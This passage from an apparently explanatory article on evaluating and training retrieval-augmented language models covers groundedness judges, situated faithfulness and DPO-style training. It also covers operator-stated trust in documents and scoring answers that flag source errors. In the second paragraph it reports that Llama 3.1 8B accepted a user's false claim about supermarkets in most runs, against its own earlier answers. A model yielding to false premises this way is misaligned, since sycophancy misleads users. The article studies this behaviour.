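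Deciding where a claim came from is harder than spotting an error. Perez compared the judge, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, with a human annotator on 2,203 claims. They chose the same label for 85.0% of the claims and agreed on whether a claim was acceptable for 91.6%. In 88 of the 330 disagreements, the human thought a claim such as "convenience stores offer limited fresh produce" followed from the brief, while the judge attributed it to outside knowledge. The two differed on which claims rely on background knowledge, a difficulty that ordinary groundedness judges also have.

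Perez also tested whether models would stick to the brief when a user contradicted it. The last Chicago question praised the area's supermarkets, but the brief listed none. Llama 3.1 8B had stated in its earlier answers that there were no supermarkets, yet it accepted the user's claim in eight of ten runs. Reading a document accurately and sticking to it under pressure are evidently separate skills. A model could earn up to 30 points for resisting such false premises across the three cities, and scores ranged from 1 to 23. Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters scored 4, and Gemma 4 of the same size scored at least 22.5.

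### Reading groundedness and correctness together

Labelling every claim twice takes a lot of work, so many teams give each answer two scores, one for groundedness against the retrieved text and one for correctness against a reference answer. Red Hat's *AutoRAG evaluation metrics*, documentation for a tool that tunes RAG systems, explains how to read the two together. High faithfulness (groundedness) with low correctness means the answer follows the retrieved text, but the text lacks the most accurate answer. High correctness with low faithfulness means the model is drawing on its training. If answers are correct despite poor retrieval, the model is compensating for the retrieval, and Red Hat warns that this may not last on questions outside the test set.

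These are good first guesses, but each pattern has other causes. An answer can be faithful and incorrect because the model said it lacked evidence on a question it could have answered, as Gupta and colleagues point out. The reference answer may also be out of date. A correct answer can score low on faithfulness because the judge missed the support or because the model added unsupported detail. A team can usually tell these causes apart by reading 20 or 30 failures next to their documents. If the document contains the right answer and the model missed it, the model needs work. Otherwise, the document or the search does.

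Telling whether a false answer was faithful to a bad source requires scoring the same answer for both groundedness and truth. The FACTS suite reports separate scores for grounding and closed-book knowledge, but they come from different questions, so they can't be used this way.

### Training a model to decide when to follow

The next step is to train a model to follow good documents and reject bad ones. Ordinary training already affects this balance, not always for the better. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) cites findings that instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, can make it rely less on its context when the context conflicts with what the model already knows.

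Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, call the goal situated faithfulness, which means answering correctly whether the document is right or wrong. They pair each question with one right and one wrong document, measure the model's accuracy with each kind, and average the two accuracies to get the situated faithfulness score. A model can't be more accurate with wrong documents than with no document, except by luck.

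They used questions from six datasets. For one of these, they collected Reddit posts with real factual mistakes. For most of the others, GPT-4o edited correct documents to support a false answer. They then tried several ways for a model to choose between the document's answer and its own:

- The prompt warns that the document may be wrong and asks for a final answer directly.
- The model writes down both answers, assesses its confidence in each and then decides.
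- A fixed rule uses the model's own answer if its confidence is above a threshold, such as 0.5, and the document's answer otherwise.

They also trained Llama 3 8B with DPO to improve the written comparison. If the model's own answer was wrong, they gave it a correct document and used its explanation of why the document was right as the preferred response. The rejected response was the explanation it wrote after they falsely told it the document was wrong. If the model's own answer was right, they reversed the roles. One question came with a false document in which Richard Daley was mayor of Philadelphia for 21 years. Before training, the model recalled Daley's years as mayor of Chicago but still answered Philadelphia. After training, it answered Chicago.

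The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the six datasets. The last column gives the break-even point for these results, the share of correct documents below which the method beats simply following the document.

| Model and method | Right documents | Wrong documents | Better than following if fewer documents are right than |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, follows the document | 93.3 | 10.1 | |
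| GPT-4o mini, warned in the prompt | 91.6 | 46.2 | 96% |
| GPT-4o mini, written comparison | 87.1 | 51.9 | 87% |
| Llama 3 8B, follows the document | 91.8 | 10.2 | |
| Llama 3 8B, written comparison | 79.5 | 27.5 | 58% |
| Llama 3 8B, confidence threshold | 74.1 | 43.3 | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained comparison | 82.5 | 42.3 | 77% |

When the document is wrong, the trained Llama model is four times as accurate as the model that simply follows its documents. That is close to the best it could do, since it answers only 47.4% of questions correctly without a document. But it loses nine points of accuracy when the document is right, probably mostly by replacing true answers with false ones. If 92% of a company's documents are right, the trained model would answer about 79% of questions correctly, against 85% for the model that simply follows them.

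This loss does not show in the main score, which improves from 51.0 to 62.4 with training. Huang and colleagues calculate that score by averaging the two accuracies, which amounts to assuming that half of all documents are wrong. The assumption suits a stress test, but few companies have such a high share of wrong documents.

The best result in the table needed no training. Warning GPT-4o mini that the document might be wrong lowered its score by under two points on right documents and raised it by 36 points on wrong ones. However, most of the wrong documents contradict facts the model probably knows, and the warning would help much less with documents about a company's internal policies.

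### Learning from documents that are right and wrong

Other researchers choose training questions by which source got them right. Yan, Liu and Ling (2025), in *RPO*, had a model answer each question with and without retrieved documents and kept only the questions where exactly one of the answers was correct. These are the "only the document" and "only the model" rows of the 1,000-question example. The training software prefers the correct answer in each pair, as in DPO, and adds a term for the retrieved text D:

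± (β / |D|) log[π(D|x) / π₀(D|x)]

Here x is the question, |D| is the length of the text, and π and π₀ are the probabilities from the model in training and the original model. The sign is plus if the document-based answer was right and minus if the model's own answer was right. Training therefore raises the probability of retrieved text that helped and lowers the probability of text that misled. Dividing by the length keeps long documents from dominating.

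Llama 2 7B's accuracy on PopQA, a set of questions about well-known and obscure subjects, rose from 48.8% to 55.8%. On questions where every retrieved document was wrong, it rose from 18.6% to 23.5%, compared with 19.3% for ordinary DPO. The small gain on these questions suggests that most of the overall improvement came from questions with at least one usable document. An advantage of training on natural conflicts rather than made-up false documents is that the mix of examples can reflect how often the search component is right.

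Each of the 1,653 examples in *Finetune-RAG* (Lee, Lin and Tan, 2025) has a prompt containing a question, a correct passage and a plausible but fictitious one, and a target answer that uses only the correct passage. After brief training on 80% of the examples, Llama 3.1 8B answered 98.2% of the test questions accurately, up from 77.0%, as judged by GPT-4o.

The model never has to override its documents here, because one of them is right. The instructions forbid it to add its own knowledge. The training signal came from the people who built the dataset, who knew which passage was false. A groundedness score could not have supplied that signal, because an answer copied from the fictitious passage would also be perfectly grounded.

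The 98.2% probably overstates how well this would work elsewhere. The test questions came from the same dataset as the training questions, so the model may have learned how that dataset's fictitious passages tend to read. The method also doesn't help when all the documents are wrong. Still, it makes sense to teach models to compare documents, particularly because models in the Synthetic Web experiment rarely searched further when their sources disagreed.

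### Telling the system how far to trust its documents

All of these methods fix the degree of trust in the documents during training or in the prompt, and the last column of the table shows why that is a problem. As the share of right documents rises, each method's accuracy changes linearly from its result on wrong documents to its result on right ones, and the most accurate method depends on that share. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham and Tran, 2026) proves more generally that the best achievable score forms a convex curve, and that any fixed rule falls below it wherever another rule is better.

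Researchers tested 13 methods on questions about facts in the Wikidata database. They asked the same question with correct facts supplied, with a necessary fact missing, with the answer replaced by a false one, and with correct and false facts together. A right answer scored +1, a wrong one −1 and a refusal 0. With a Qwen model, methods that follow the context or leave the choice to the model scored 64 to 72 out of 100 when the supplied facts were correct, and between −57 and −74 when the supplied answer was false.

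AdaCAD, an existing method, compares the model's word probabilities with and without the document and gives the document more weight the more they differ. On false contexts, this weight averaged 0.375 when the model's own answer was right and 0.367 when it was wrong, so the size of the disagreement gave practically no information about which source to believe. When the context was false but the model could answer the question alone, AdaCAD was wrong 69.7% of the time, compared with 19.9% for a plain reader.

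Pham and Tran therefore ask the person running the system to state how often its documents are right. Before answering, the model writes down what it knows about the facts in the document, six times over, because a model tends to repeat what it knows and vary what it guesses. Two small trained components then estimate the probability that each candidate answer is correct. If π₀ is the share of right documents in the training data and π is the stated share, the system adjusts the odds of every answer that comes from the document:

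new odds = old odds × [π / (1 − π)] / [π₀ / (1 − π₀)]

Suppose the system gives a document's answer a 20% chance of being right, after training on data where a quarter of the documents were right. If the operator states that 60% of documents are right, that chance rises to 53%. If the operator states 92%, it rises to 90%. The system gives the most probable answer if that answer's probability is above one half, and otherwise declines to answer. The threshold is one half because an answer with probability q scores q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 on average, which is positive only if q is above one half.

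With the Qwen model, when the stated share was the true one and half or fewer of the documents were right, the system beat the best other method by 21 to 26 points. Its lead shrank toward zero as the documents approached perfect accuracy, where following them is already the best policy.

Results were weaker on outside data. On ClashEval passages, the system with a Llama model gave its answers an average probability of 49%, but only 18% were right. On questions about housing law, where the Qwen model was usually wrong by itself, the system scored 2.0 and a plain reader scored 11.4. An operator also has to check a sample of the documents by hand to find out how often they are right. That is feasible for a company's own files but much harder for the open web, where the share of correct documents varies from question to question.

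### Reporting both answers

A model can avoid choosing between its source document and what it learned in training by reporting what the document says, noting the conflict, and letting the reader decide. Before committing to an answer, Pham and Tran's system writes out what the context says, what the model learned in training, and whether the two conflict. They cite earlier work on this idea. A 2023 system gave two answers side by side, one from the document and one from the model, and 2024 work argued for one answer per source and found that models rarely answer this way.

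Current tests give models little reason to report a source's error and then correct it. The bridge answer, for example, gives the page's date of 1923, corrects it to 1932, and makes three uncontroversial claims. The table shows how different checks would grade this answer if their judges applied the rules literally.

| Check | "The page gives 1923" | "The bridge opened in 1932" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
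| Ragas faithfulness, against the page | Supported | Unsupported | 4 of 5 |
| FACTS Grounding, against the page | Supported | Unsupported | Fail |
| FActScore, against Wikipedia | Unsupported, or dropped as irrelevant | Supported | 4 of 5, or 4 of 4 |
| Perez's labels, with the page as the brief | Brief-true | Hallucination | 4 of 5 acceptable |

Checking against Wikipedia corrects the grade for 1932 but can introduce a new grading error, because an encyclopedia doesn't record the contents of a particular faulty web page. The most transparent answer can therefore lose a point whichever source the evaluator uses.

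Short-answer tests don't reward disclosing the conflict either. Pham and Tran score only the final answer, so an answer that explains the conflict gets the same score as a bare "1932". The prompts in *FutureBench* (2026), a benchmark on knowledge conflicts, let a model trust the context, use its own knowledge or reply "NOT_SUPPORTED", but they tell it not to explain, so a model that notices a conflict can't mention it.

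A fairer metric would check each claim against whatever the claim is about. It would check "the page gives 1923" against the page and "the bridge opened in 1932" against an outside reference. The transparent answer would then score 5 of 5, and the one that copies 1923 would score 3 of 4. An answer that gives 1932 without mentioning the page's date would score 4 of 4, so the metric would also need a separate mark for mentioning the disagreement.

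It would also have to count false alarms. In the 1,000-question example with documents that are 92% accurate, the document and the model disagree on up to 356 questions, and the document is right on 276 of them. If the model flagged every disagreement, more than three-quarters of its flags would be on correct documents, and readers would soon ignore the warnings. If it flagged only the answers where the example system would have overridden its document, it would flag about 34, and 28 of those flags would point to a real error.

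Warnings also make bad documents easier to find. A team can count how many warnings each page triggers in live traffic, without any reference answers, and have someone check the most frequently flagged pages first.
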